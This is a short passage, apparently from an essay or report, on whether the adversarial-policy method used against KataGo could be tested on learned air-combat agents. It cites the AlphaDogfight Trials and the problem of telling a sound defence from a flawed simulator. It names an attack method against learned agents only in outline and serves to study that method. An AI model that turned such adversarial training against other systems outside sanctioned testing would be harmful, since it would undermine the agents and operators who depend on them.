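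None of these field tests had a learned agent on each side. The final of the AlphaDogfight Trials came closest, since both finalists had trained by reinforcement learning, but they met in a simulator, and the later flights replaced one of them with a human pilot. In a real test using the method applied to KataGo, the attacker would need far more practice than anyone could afford in real aircraft, so it would have to train in a simulator first. If it then failed in the air, the researchers would still have to find out whether the defence was sound or the simulator was wrong.
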